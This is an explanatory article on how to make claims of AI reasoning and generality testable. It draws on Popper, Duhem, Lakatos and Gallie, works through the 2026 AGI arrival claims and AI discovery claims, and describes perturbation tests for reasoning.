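# Testing claims that AI systems reason or are becoming more general

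## Kinds of claim about reasoning and generality, and what makes a claim testable

Researchers, companies and critics disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems reason and whether they are becoming more general. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, means drawing a conclusion from information by steps that support the conclusion. Generality means competence across many kinds of task, which a program that only plays chess lacks. Nobody can observe either property directly, so people infer both from what a system does on tests. Much of the disagreement is about which inferences the tests justify.

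The everyday claims "this model reasons" and "AI is becoming more general" may well be true, but no particular result counts against either as stated. If a model gets a simple logic puzzle wrong, a defender of the first claim can reply that people get logic puzzles wrong too, and people reason. If next year's models improve at programming but not at reading maps, a defender of the second claim will point to the programming and a critic to the maps, and neither will have said beforehand how much improvement on which tasks would count.

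Michael Eisenstein's *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), a feature in *Nature*, reports two opposing verdicts on whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can reason. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and his team asked GPT-4 for code that draws a unicorn, altered the code to remove the horn, and asked GPT-4 to repair it. The model found the head and put the horn back, which Bubeck called "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist at the biotechnology firm Dyania Health, gave the model 21 challenges, found its answers inadequate, and judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". Both observations can be correct even though the verdicts contradict each other, because a model can repair the drawing and still fail other problems.

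### Four kinds of claim

Bubeck's verdict is an existence claim, which is true if there is reasoning anywhere in what the system does. It has the same logical form as "unicorns exist", the sentence that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses to explain why Popper, the philosopher of science, did not accept verifiability as the mark of a scientific statement. One sighting would establish that unicorns exist, but no failed search refutes the claim, because there may be a unicorn somewhere nobody has looked. Similarly, a model that fails one puzzle, or 21, may still reason about something else. An existence claim becomes refutable only when its defender limits the search. For example, "The model solves at least one of these 200 types of problem, under these conditions" is false if the model solves none of them.

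A threshold claim places a system above a set level. Examples are "This system is generally intelligent" and the claim that a system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several incompatible definitions. A score below the threshold refutes the claim, provided that somebody set the threshold before seeing the score. How much failure is needed to refute the claim depends on how the threshold is defined. For example, one weak ability refutes the claim that a system reaches the level of a typical adult in each of ten abilities, but may not refute the claim that it reaches that level on average.

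A trend claim, such as "AI is becoming more general", compares at least two dates. Testers can refute it by showing that breadth stayed flat or shrank between those dates, provided they used the same tasks and conditions both times and chose the systems by the same rule, such as taking the best available on each date. One disappointing release does not refute the claim, because a trend can include exceptions. A higher score on a single test does not establish it either, since a system can get much better at programming without getting any broader.

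An impossibility claim is the universal claim that no system of a given type reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's example of such a statement, the law of conservation of energy expressed as "There is no perpetual motion machine". A single genuine counterexample refutes a universal claim, so this is logically the easiest of the four kinds to refute. In practice, its defenders can deny that an apparent counterexample is genuine. LLMs sometimes beat people on reasoning tasks, but *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that this "sporadic outperformance" does not prove genuine reasoning and is often a sign of overfitting to common patterns.

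That reply is fair when success is sporadic. But unless the defender also states how much success, and how varied, would be more than sporadic, they can give the same reply to any success.

Some claims also can't be tested by performance because they rest on definitions. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning are "incommensurable with transformer computations", the transformer being the network design behind most LLMs. Since no success by these systems could weaken that claim, their failures can't support it either. The argument may still be a good one, but it has to be judged on its account of the definitions and the mechanism.

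People often confuse the claim that a system can't do something with the claim that it does it unreliably, which is a claim about a rate. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that she hesitated to speak of "knowing" or "understanding" in a system that does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. Such a system has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen problem, so one success is no evidence against the claim that it is unreliable. If the problems are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 14, where it is about 4.4%. Fourteen straight successes would therefore be substantial evidence against the claim that a system is at most 80% reliable.

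### Falsifiability

Popper's interest in refutation came from a contrast he drew as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends near massive bodies, which the physics of the day made improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have shown the theory was wrong. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler. He concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation is incompatible with it, and that support counts only when it comes from a test the theory might have failed. For this, he wrote, "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A falsification criterion in this sense is a result, named before the test, that would count as showing a claim false.

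The timing matters because a defender can adjust almost any theory to fit the results once they are known. Popper thought Marxism had begun as a science that made real predictions, and that its followers had turned it into dogma by adding assumptions to fit whatever happened. He still saw value in unfalsifiable ideas, because some are enlightening and some later become testable.

Popper also required that other people be able to check the refuting observation, which can be hard with claims about AI. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that nobody could reproduce the Microsoft experiments because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) makes the objection more general. Outsiders cannot search the training data, developers keep updating the models, and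 scientists who report a discovery by an LLM seldom publish the whole exchange that led to it. Mossel concludes that claims of LLM reasoning fail Popper's requirement, and asks for four things to be public whenever someone credits a discovery to an AI system: the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model, and the log of prompts and responses.

The demand for training data makes sense for discoveries. If a model produces a proof, only a search of its training data can show whether the proof was already there. But the demand seems too strong as a general condition for a claim to be refutable. A tester can write new problems after the model's training has ended and refute a claim about its performance on them without seeing the training data.

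### The Duhem problem

Popper conceded that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a hypothesis, because the observation may itself be mistaken. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had already given a deeper reason at the start of the twentieth century. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

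The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also came out wrong, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. It did not exist, and Einstein later explained the anomaly with general relativity.

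A reasoning test has the same structure. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a puzzle. The expectation of a right answer depended on the hypothesis that the model can reason about such puzzles, but also on the assumptions that the prompt was clear, the surrounding software passed on the whole puzzle, and the scoring program read the reply correctly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a failure of capability, because it may have other causes, such as unstable generation, ambiguous wording or faulty answer parsing. A sceptic can likewise attribute a right answer to a hint in the prompt or a copy of the puzzle in the training data. The same problem arises outside tests of reasoning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how to run and evaluate such models, one method's speed advantage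 vanished when the comparison was rerun on a single engine, the software that executes the model.

The excuse for Uranus was good because it made a separate prediction that astronomers could check. Excuses for a failed AI test can meet the same standard. If the scoring program was at fault, a person who reads the raw replies will find correct answers in them. If the prompt was at fault, a clearer prompt will raise the score on fresh problems. If the predicted result doesn't appear, the excuse fails, as the proposed planet Vulcan did. It helps to agree before the test which repairs are allowed and how many, since a defender with unlimited rewordings will eventually find one that works. Testing still requires some judgement. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows rules but which a later court can overturn.

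### The basic terms of measurement

A construct is a property that testers can't observe directly and must infer from results. Skill at arithmetic is a construct, because testers see only the answers. An operationalisation is the rule that turns a construct into something measurable, such as "skill at arithmetic is the share of these sums answered correctly". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adopts a finer scheme from Wallach and colleagues, which separates the loose background concept, the explicit definition made from it, the measuring instrument, and the resulting measurements. It also cites a review of 445 LLM benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that more than half used a contested definition or none.

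A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. One example is a set of 500 school algebra problems with an answer key and one point for each correct answer.

Performance is what a system scored on given tasks under given conditions, such as 430 of 500 problems in one run. Capability is what the system would reliably succeed at if it tried, a definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosophical literature. A system can have a capability and still perform badly, as when a model solves the algebra but writes "seven" where the scoring program accepts only "7". Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) therefore argues that testers have to infer a capability from varied performance data rather than a single score, with some understanding of how the capability affects results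 on different tasks.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. If the 500 problems and their solutions were on a website that the developer collected, a high score may reflect memorization. The harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and context during a test, so a model may fail at long multiplication in a bare harness and succeed in one that includes a calculator. The term "human-level" has a definite meaning only relative to a human baseline, which is the set of scores that a described group of people obtained on the same tasks under the same conditions, for instance 100 adults who worked through the algebra problems without help.

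### A template for a testable claim

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM evaluation, recommends that authors state the intended interpretation, the population, how they administer the test and the decision it is meant to inform before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability. Carro and colleagues list what an evaluation report should contain, including the system's version, its settings and tools, the prompts, the metric and the baseline. A testable claim needs most of these details, plus a date and a falsification criterion. The table fills in the template for an ordinary claim about an imaginary Model M.

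| Element | What the claimant has to fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The exact model and its settings | Model M, version 2.1, default settings |
| Capability | What the system can supposedly do | Multiply two four-digit whole numbers |
| Population of tasks | All the tasks the claim covers, and how testers sample them | All 81 million ordered pairs from 1,000 to 9,999; a random 1,000 drawn after the claim is public |
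| Test conditions | Prompt, harness, attempts and scoring | One fixed prompt, no calculator or code, one attempt; a person rereads every reply marked wrong |
| Comparison group | Who or what gives the score a scale | 100 adults with pencil and paper, ten of the same problems each |
| Threshold | The level claimed | Correct on at least 95% of the population |
| Date | When the test must be complete | 31 December 2026 |
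| Refuting result | The falsification criterion | 930 or fewer correct out of 1,000 |

The figure in the last row is below 950 because scores vary from sample to sample. A system with a true success rate of exactly 95% would average 950 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. A score of 930 is almost three standard deviations below that average, and such a system would score that low in fewer than one in two hundred samples. A score of 940 would be disappointing but would not refute the claim, and the claimant should say so in advance. This criterion doesn't use the adults' scores, which would matter if the claim were that Model M multiplies better than people do.

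Suppose Model M gets 990 right. This result supports the claim in the table, but it doesn't show whether Model M reasons or whether it can divide. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the general point that evidence supports a particular claim, and that stronger claims need more evidence.

The rows also change with the kind of claim. An existence claim needs a population small enough to search completely. A trend claim needs two systems and two dates, with the other conditions held constant. An impossibility claim is refuted by successes, so its defender has to say beforehand how many would be enough and what checks would rule out luck and contamination.

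## Why current claims are hard to refute

In September 2026 two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived or was beginning. Their statements were too vague to fill in most rows of the template above. Part of the problem is that "AGI" has no agreed definition, so people who agree on every test score can still disagree about whether the word applies. Other claims are clear, such as that a model made a particular scientific discovery, but outsiders often can't see the records needed to refute them.

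### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives a fuller, more guarded remark, in which Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it might be about this model. No test of Astra that month could contradict this, because it predicts what people will conclude later. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had anything to do with the company's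 agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post didn't mention that criterion. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that the idea stays hypothetical until one person builds such a business with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone. Huang also had money at stake. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That is a reason to want a criterion that somebody else can apply, though it doesn't make him wrong.

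Reports differ on whether Brockman named a definition. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it paraphrases as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter's wording, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a different and more demanding condition. Brockman's account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* supports the AGI Society's finding. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected an agreed moment when it arrived, but that this moment had not come. He cared more about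 whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, however engineers build its memory, but he gave no test for that.

If he did mean the charter definition, testing his claim would require knowing the share of economically valuable work at which Astra outperforms people. OpenAI's launch results include 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, but neither figure is that share. To measure it, someone would have to list the work, decide how to weight it and find human workers for comparison.

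The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, published its comparison on 10 September. The society concedes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to converse like a person; the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers can't explain from its design; the Coffee Test, in which it must make coffee in an unfamiliar home; and the Employment Test, in which it must do the jobs that people do for pay.

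The AGI Society gives evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. It says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the society's comparison separates direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable test. The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI.

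The separation matters because a system that hasn't been tested on an ability may still have it. Astra would need a robot body even to attempt the Coffee Test, so its missing score there isn't evidence either way. A defender also can't substitute an older model's result, since the claim is about Astra.

Two analysts at the consultancy Forrester reached a different verdict on the same model, classifying Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools. According to Diario TI, they also conceded that its learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. The AGI Society and Forrester did not dispute Astra's scores but disagreed about what the scores had to show.

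### How the definition decides the verdict

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, built a procedure for comparing definitions of AGI, called DAF-AGI. It doesn't test any AI system. It takes a definition and asks how well it would serve a public body that had to rule on whether some system meets it. Aguilera Briones scores each definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

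- **Operationalizability:** could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
- **Generality:** does it require breadth across different domains, which somebody fixed before seeing the results?
- **Autonomy:** does it state whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Reference standard:** does it specify the comparison, such as the median adult or an expert in the field?
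- **Stability:** does the rule keep its meaning over time, with any change applying only to future results?

A further, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the result of applying it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones does not total the scores, arguing that a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

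A definition determines which results would refute a claim that uses it, but no result can refute the definition itself, because it is not a hypothesis about the world. Aguilera Briones therefore also applied the procedure to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed this claim from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, rather than taking it from one source. The table gives the scores in the order of the list above, along with the verdict on the claim under each family of definitions.

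| Family | What counts as the achievement | Scores | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people on a set of tasks | Partial, low, low, low, low | Can certify it, if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human workers | Partial on all five | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Capability levels | A place on a scale of depth and breadth | Partial, high, high, partial, partial | "Emerging" AGI, below the competent level |
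| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult across a full range of abilities | High, high, partial, high, partial | Does not certify it |
| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks efficiently | High, high, partial, high, partial | Does not certify it |
| Deflationary | Rejects any single threshold | Low; the rest do not apply | Declines to answer |

The claim passes under only one family of definitions, the one that scores worst as a public standard. Someone who hears "a well-educated adult" may picture a person with an ordinary adult's whole range of abilities, which is roughly what the psychometric definition requires. But the claim only requires the system to outperform such an adult on many tasks taken one at a time. A system could outperform the adult on all of them and still be unable to remember last week's conversation.

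It is unclear how much this result shows, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families, worded the claim and did all of the scoring, and concedes that nobody has checked whether independent scorers would agree. A second way of grouping the definitions gave a similar split, but it came from the same author. The outcome is also rather unsurprising, because the claim mentions only success on individual tasks and so could not satisfy any definition that requires more.

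The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, which makes it old. The best competition entry then solved 24% of the private set of ARC-AGI-2, the skill-acquisition family's puzzles. Astra has since scored 62.7% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. Yet the benchmark's maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize, denies that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would prove a system is AGI. A "high" for operationalizability therefore seems generous to this family, because people can agree on a system's score but have not agreed on what score would confirm the claim.

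One contract did once include a procedure for deciding whether AGI had been reached. According to Aguilera Briones, who draws on public documents, the 2019 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft apparently let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they amended the terms again, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, he could use the term without starting the dispute over money it might once have caused.

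### Essentially contested concepts

Better evidence about AI systems may not end the disagreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people who understand certain concepts well will keep disputing their proper use. His examples included art and democracy. Such a concept expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently. New circumstances can change how people apply the concept. Each party knows that the others use it differently, and all trace their use to an exemplar they all accept.

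Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in which each team has its own style of bowling. One team bowls the fastest, another has the best spin, and no rule states which style counts for more. Each team's supporters insist that their team is the true champion, and filming the matches in greater detail wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Aguilera Briones thinks that "intelligence" shares several of these features. Calling something intelligent is a compliment, intelligence has many parts, and rival camps know that they use the word differently. The framework leaves open whether the camps accept a common exemplar, though an ordinary adult human seems a natural candidate. Even a partial fit supports the prediction that evidence about capabilities alone will not settle the dispute.

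The Huxiu article argues that the disagreement over Astra is evidence that it isn't AGI, because the controversy would have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow if Gallie is right about the concept, because people would then keep arguing whatever Astra could do. People still dispute the meaning of democracy, and it would be odd to infer from this that no country is a democracy.

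Gallie's account is also easy to overuse, since some disputes arise only because two people use one word with two meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests checking for this by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Suppose one person uses AGI to mean a system that can do most paid work, and another uses it to mean a system that learns new games as quickly as people do. Without the word, they have two separate claims, and they may find that they agree about both. If they still argue about which kind of system deserves the name, they disagree about what is worth calling intelligence, and Gallie's account applies. Either way, a tester can refute the claim about paid work before anyone agrees on the name, as long as the claimant keeps to one meaning.

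### Revising a test or protecting a theory

Sticking to one meaning is hard when the results are unwelcome. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics, illustrated this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The formula is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it does not, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

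One character responds by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos called monster-barring. This saves the formula, and the same move would save it from the next counterexample. A better response is to go back to the proof, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. The hollow cube can't be stretched flat, so the proof never covered it. This response also excludes the hollow cube, but for a reason that doesn't depend on wanting to save the formula, and it identifies in advance which other solids the proof doesn't cover.

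Lakatos later made a similar distinction for the natural sciences. Scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. He called the change progressive if the altered theory predicts new facts, some of which are confirmed, and degenerating if it only accounts for known results. By this standard, the prediction of Neptune was progressive, and the prediction of Vulcan would have been too if astronomers had found the planet.

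The argument over Astra produced such an accusation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about LLMs, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang had defined nothing, but accused Marcus of moving the goalposts himself. It said that he had helped write a psychometric definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, some of which looked more like tests of superintelligence.

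Marcus can't have designed the ten tasks to keep Astra out, because he and Brundage published them in December 2024, well before Astra and before the psychometric definition appeared in October 2025. Forrester still has a point about the effect, since a critic with two published criteria can cite whichever one the latest model fails. Similarly, a company selling a new model can cite whichever of two definitions the model meets. Naming one criterion as decisive before the next release would remove the suspicion that it was chosen to suit the result.

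Sceptics sometimes have good reason to change a test. Suppose someone believed in 2015 that only a generally intelligent machine could converse like a person, and now demands something harder because chatbots can do it. They still believe that machines lack general intelligence, but no longer believe that conversation measures it. Lakatos would ask what else the new position predicts. The change is informative if the sceptic predicts where a fluent chatbot will fail and it does fail there, but not if the only reason given is that the machine passed.

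Aguilera Briones turns this into a procedural rule that revisions should be public, leave old results interpretable and apply only to results nobody has yet seen. The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 met most of these conditions. Its makers announced and justified the new version publicly, but it was so much harder that nobody can compare scores on the two versions directly. Even a revision made in good faith can therefore make a claim about a trend harder to check.

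### Mossel's argument about missing evidence

A claim can be clear and still escape refutation because nobody outside the company can examine it. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) makes this argument against reports that LLMs have derived new science. Outsiders can't check these reports properly because the training data is private, the models keep changing, and the exchanges with them are unpublished.

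Even if a developer opened its training data to everyone, a search could miss an earlier version of a discovery written in another language or notation. Updates to the model can prevent even the original team from repeating its experiment. A transcript of one conversation may also leave out information the model had, since many systems carry summaries from one chat to the next. A scientist could explain the key idea in one chat and see the model produce it in the next, and the second transcript would not show the explanation.

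Mossel adds that researchers seldom report their failed attempts, so the published successes exaggerate how often a model succeeds. Mossel also objects that supporting a claim that AI speeds up research requires an estimate of what the same people would have achieved with the same resources but without the AI, which the reports don't include.

The remedy described in the previous section is to publish the training code, searchable training data, model and transcripts. Mossel adds that reports claiming greater efficiency should list the people who worked on the project, their effort and their main resources.

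None of the four demands requires anyone to count failures. Someone could publish a complete transcript of the session that produced a proof and leave out 500 sessions that produced nothing. A list of the people involved and the hours they worked does not show what they would have achieved without the model. The demands address the worries about novelty, reproducibility and human help, but mostly leave out the two about comparison.

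### Refuting a claim and reproducing a result

Mossel derives the four demands from Popper by holding that refutability requires enough disclosure for others to repeat the experiment. This seems to conflate refutability with reproducibility. A claim is refutable if some possible observation conflicts with it, while a result is reproducible if other people can get it again. The claim "This model proved this theorem last Tuesday, and nobody had proved it before" describes an event that may never recur, but an older paper containing the proof would refute it.

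In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that he had listed these ten as open because he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom didn't need OpenAI's training data or its model to refute the claim.

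Mossel's worry about changing models is still justified, because Popper did require that others be able to check a refuting observation. If a critic reports that a chatbot fails at some kind of problem, the developer can reply that it has since updated the chatbot, and nobody can rerun the old version to check. A claim about "ChatGPT" that doesn't specify a version can be defended this way against any number of reported failures. To prevent this, developers would need to keep dated versions available for testing, which is a much smaller demand than publishing everything.

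It also helps to notice that "an AI discovered this" is several claims at once.

| Part of the claim | What would refute it | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | An error, or an experiment that fails when others repeat it | The full result and method |
| The result is new | Earlier work that contains it | A literature search, and a way to find unpublished work |
| The model supplied the main idea | The idea in a prompt or in other material people gave the model | Full transcripts, including stored context |
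| The model can do this regularly | A low success rate on similar problems | A record of every attempt, or access to the same version |
| AI made the research faster | Similar researchers doing as well without it | A comparison group |

Nothing in the right-hand column requires the training algorithm. In principle, the algorithm would let others rebuild the model and repeat everything, but Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used to train such models. Very few organisations could repeat that training, even with the code.

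As the previous section noted, a tester who poses a new problem after training has ended has little need for the training data. The data may still contain a theorem that yields the solution in two steps, but that would matter much less for a claim that the model can solve new problems of this kind than for a claim that it invented a method. The tester also writes the prompts and records the responses, so nobody has to rely on the developer for a transcript.

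Machine-checked proofs provide stronger evidence of correctness. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. Anyone can rerun the check, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor or an unreleased model wrote the proof. People must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because a subtly weaker statement can have a valid but uninteresting proof. The check also doesn't show who had the idea or how many other problems the model failed to solve.

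### Three discovery claims from 2026

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the AI company Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" can mean anything from suggesting the central idea to tidying up the analysis. Anthropic could make the claim refutable by stating which step Claude contributed that nobody had given it.

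Mossel's demands look strongest in this case. A literature search can't find results that the Copenhagen group had not published. To learn whether the group's findings reached the model that made the discovery, an investigator would need the transcripts of the discovery work and of the group's own conversations with Claude. The investigator would also have to know whether material from those conversations could have reached the model through stored context or training. Publishing all the training data might answer the question, but it could also expose the private material of people unconnected to the research. An independent examiner with permission to search the records could look only for the Copenhagen findings. If the search found nothing, some doubt would remain because, as Mossel points out, the same finding can appear in different words.

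The mathematics is easier to check. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it, so Astra can't be credited with the discovery. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

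The release does not meet Mossel's demand for a public model. The lack of public access hardly matters for judging the correctness of the manuscripts with Lean proofs, because mathematicians can run the checks and compare the formal statements with the intended ones. The other manuscripts need ordinary refereeing, and OpenAI warns that results without formal proofs may contain errors. Mathematicians can refute any of the manuscripts in the usual way, by finding a mistake in it or an earlier paper with the same result.

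The claim that the model is good at research mathematics needs different evidence. The figure of 722 measures how much OpenAI released, and the model could have attempted 1,000 problems or 100,000 to produce it. The figure also doesn't show how much the problems matter or how many of the results follow easily from known ones. Mathematicians will have to judge that manuscript by manuscript.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, supplies the missing kind of number by reporting attempts as well as successes on its set of Erdős problems. With both figures, a claim that a model solves at least 5% of the problems in the set can be refuted. Outsiders could check such a claim without the training code or data, provided they trusted the record of attempts and checked the solutions. Whether a solution was already in the literature would remain a separate question, as it was for Weil.

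The record also has to include the number of attempts at each problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A list of solved problems would make that model look fairly reliable, although 99 of every 100 attempts fail. This may not matter much to a mathematician who wants the theorem and has a proof checker to discard the failures, but it matters a good deal for the claim that the model can solve such problems when asked.

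## Testing reasoning by changing the problem

A model that answers a problem correctly may have reasoned about it, or it may have adapted the answer to a similar problem in its training data. Researchers try to tell these apart with perturbation tests, which change features of a problem and check whether success changes as a stated hypothesis predicts. In the best-known tests, LLMs from 2023 to 2025 lost accuracy when the problem changed, sometimes sharply. Small samples, ambiguous wording and some impossible puzzles explain part of these results.

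### Reasoning and approximate retrieval

For these tests, reasoning means drawing a conclusion by steps that remain valid when the content changes. Someone who multiplies to find the price of four pens can do the same for seven kiwis. The rival hypothesis is approximate retrieval, a term coined by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Melanie Mitchell explains it in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. A model that works this way can answer a question it hasn't seen before by drawing on similar questions and answers in its training data, and it may lack the more general ability that the test is meant to measure.

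Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out than contamination, because even a newly written problem may closely resemble thousands of problems in the training data. Mitchell also warns about shortcuts, which are accidental features of a test that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason.

Her classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping. Harder sums would not have exposed this, because questioners who knew the answers would still have given them away.

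LLMs find shortcuts of their own. Mitchell and her group gave several models puzzles about coloured grids, with a number standing for each colour. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini based its rule on the numerical values of the codes, a mistake that a person looking at the colours could not have made. The rule fitted the worked examples, but Gemini's grid for the test item was wrong.

### What each hypothesis predicts

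A simple problem might read, "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 7 = 29. The table shows four ways to change the problem.

| Alteration | New version | Correct answer | Prediction if the model reasons | Prediction if it retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Tomas buys 4 boxes of 15 markers and gives away 18 | 42 | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls as the numbers get less typical |
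| Irrelevant information | Five of Maya's pencils are slightly shorter than the rest | 29 | The answer stays 29 | The answer is often 24, since school problems rarely contain a number they don't use |
| Changed rules | All the numbers are in base 9 | 28 | The answer is 28 | The answer is often 29, as in base 10 |
| More steps | Maya then buys 2 more boxes, loses 3 pencils and gives half of the rest to her brother | 25 | Accuracy falls gradually | Accuracy falls sharply beyond the usual length |

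Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "12" means one nine and two ones, or eleven. Three boxes then hold thirty-three pencils, and giving away seven leaves twenty-six, which is two nines and eight ones, or "28". The numeral "29" doesn't exist in base 9. A model that gives it has used base 10 instead of the stated base 9, so the wrong answer shows what kind of mistake the model made.

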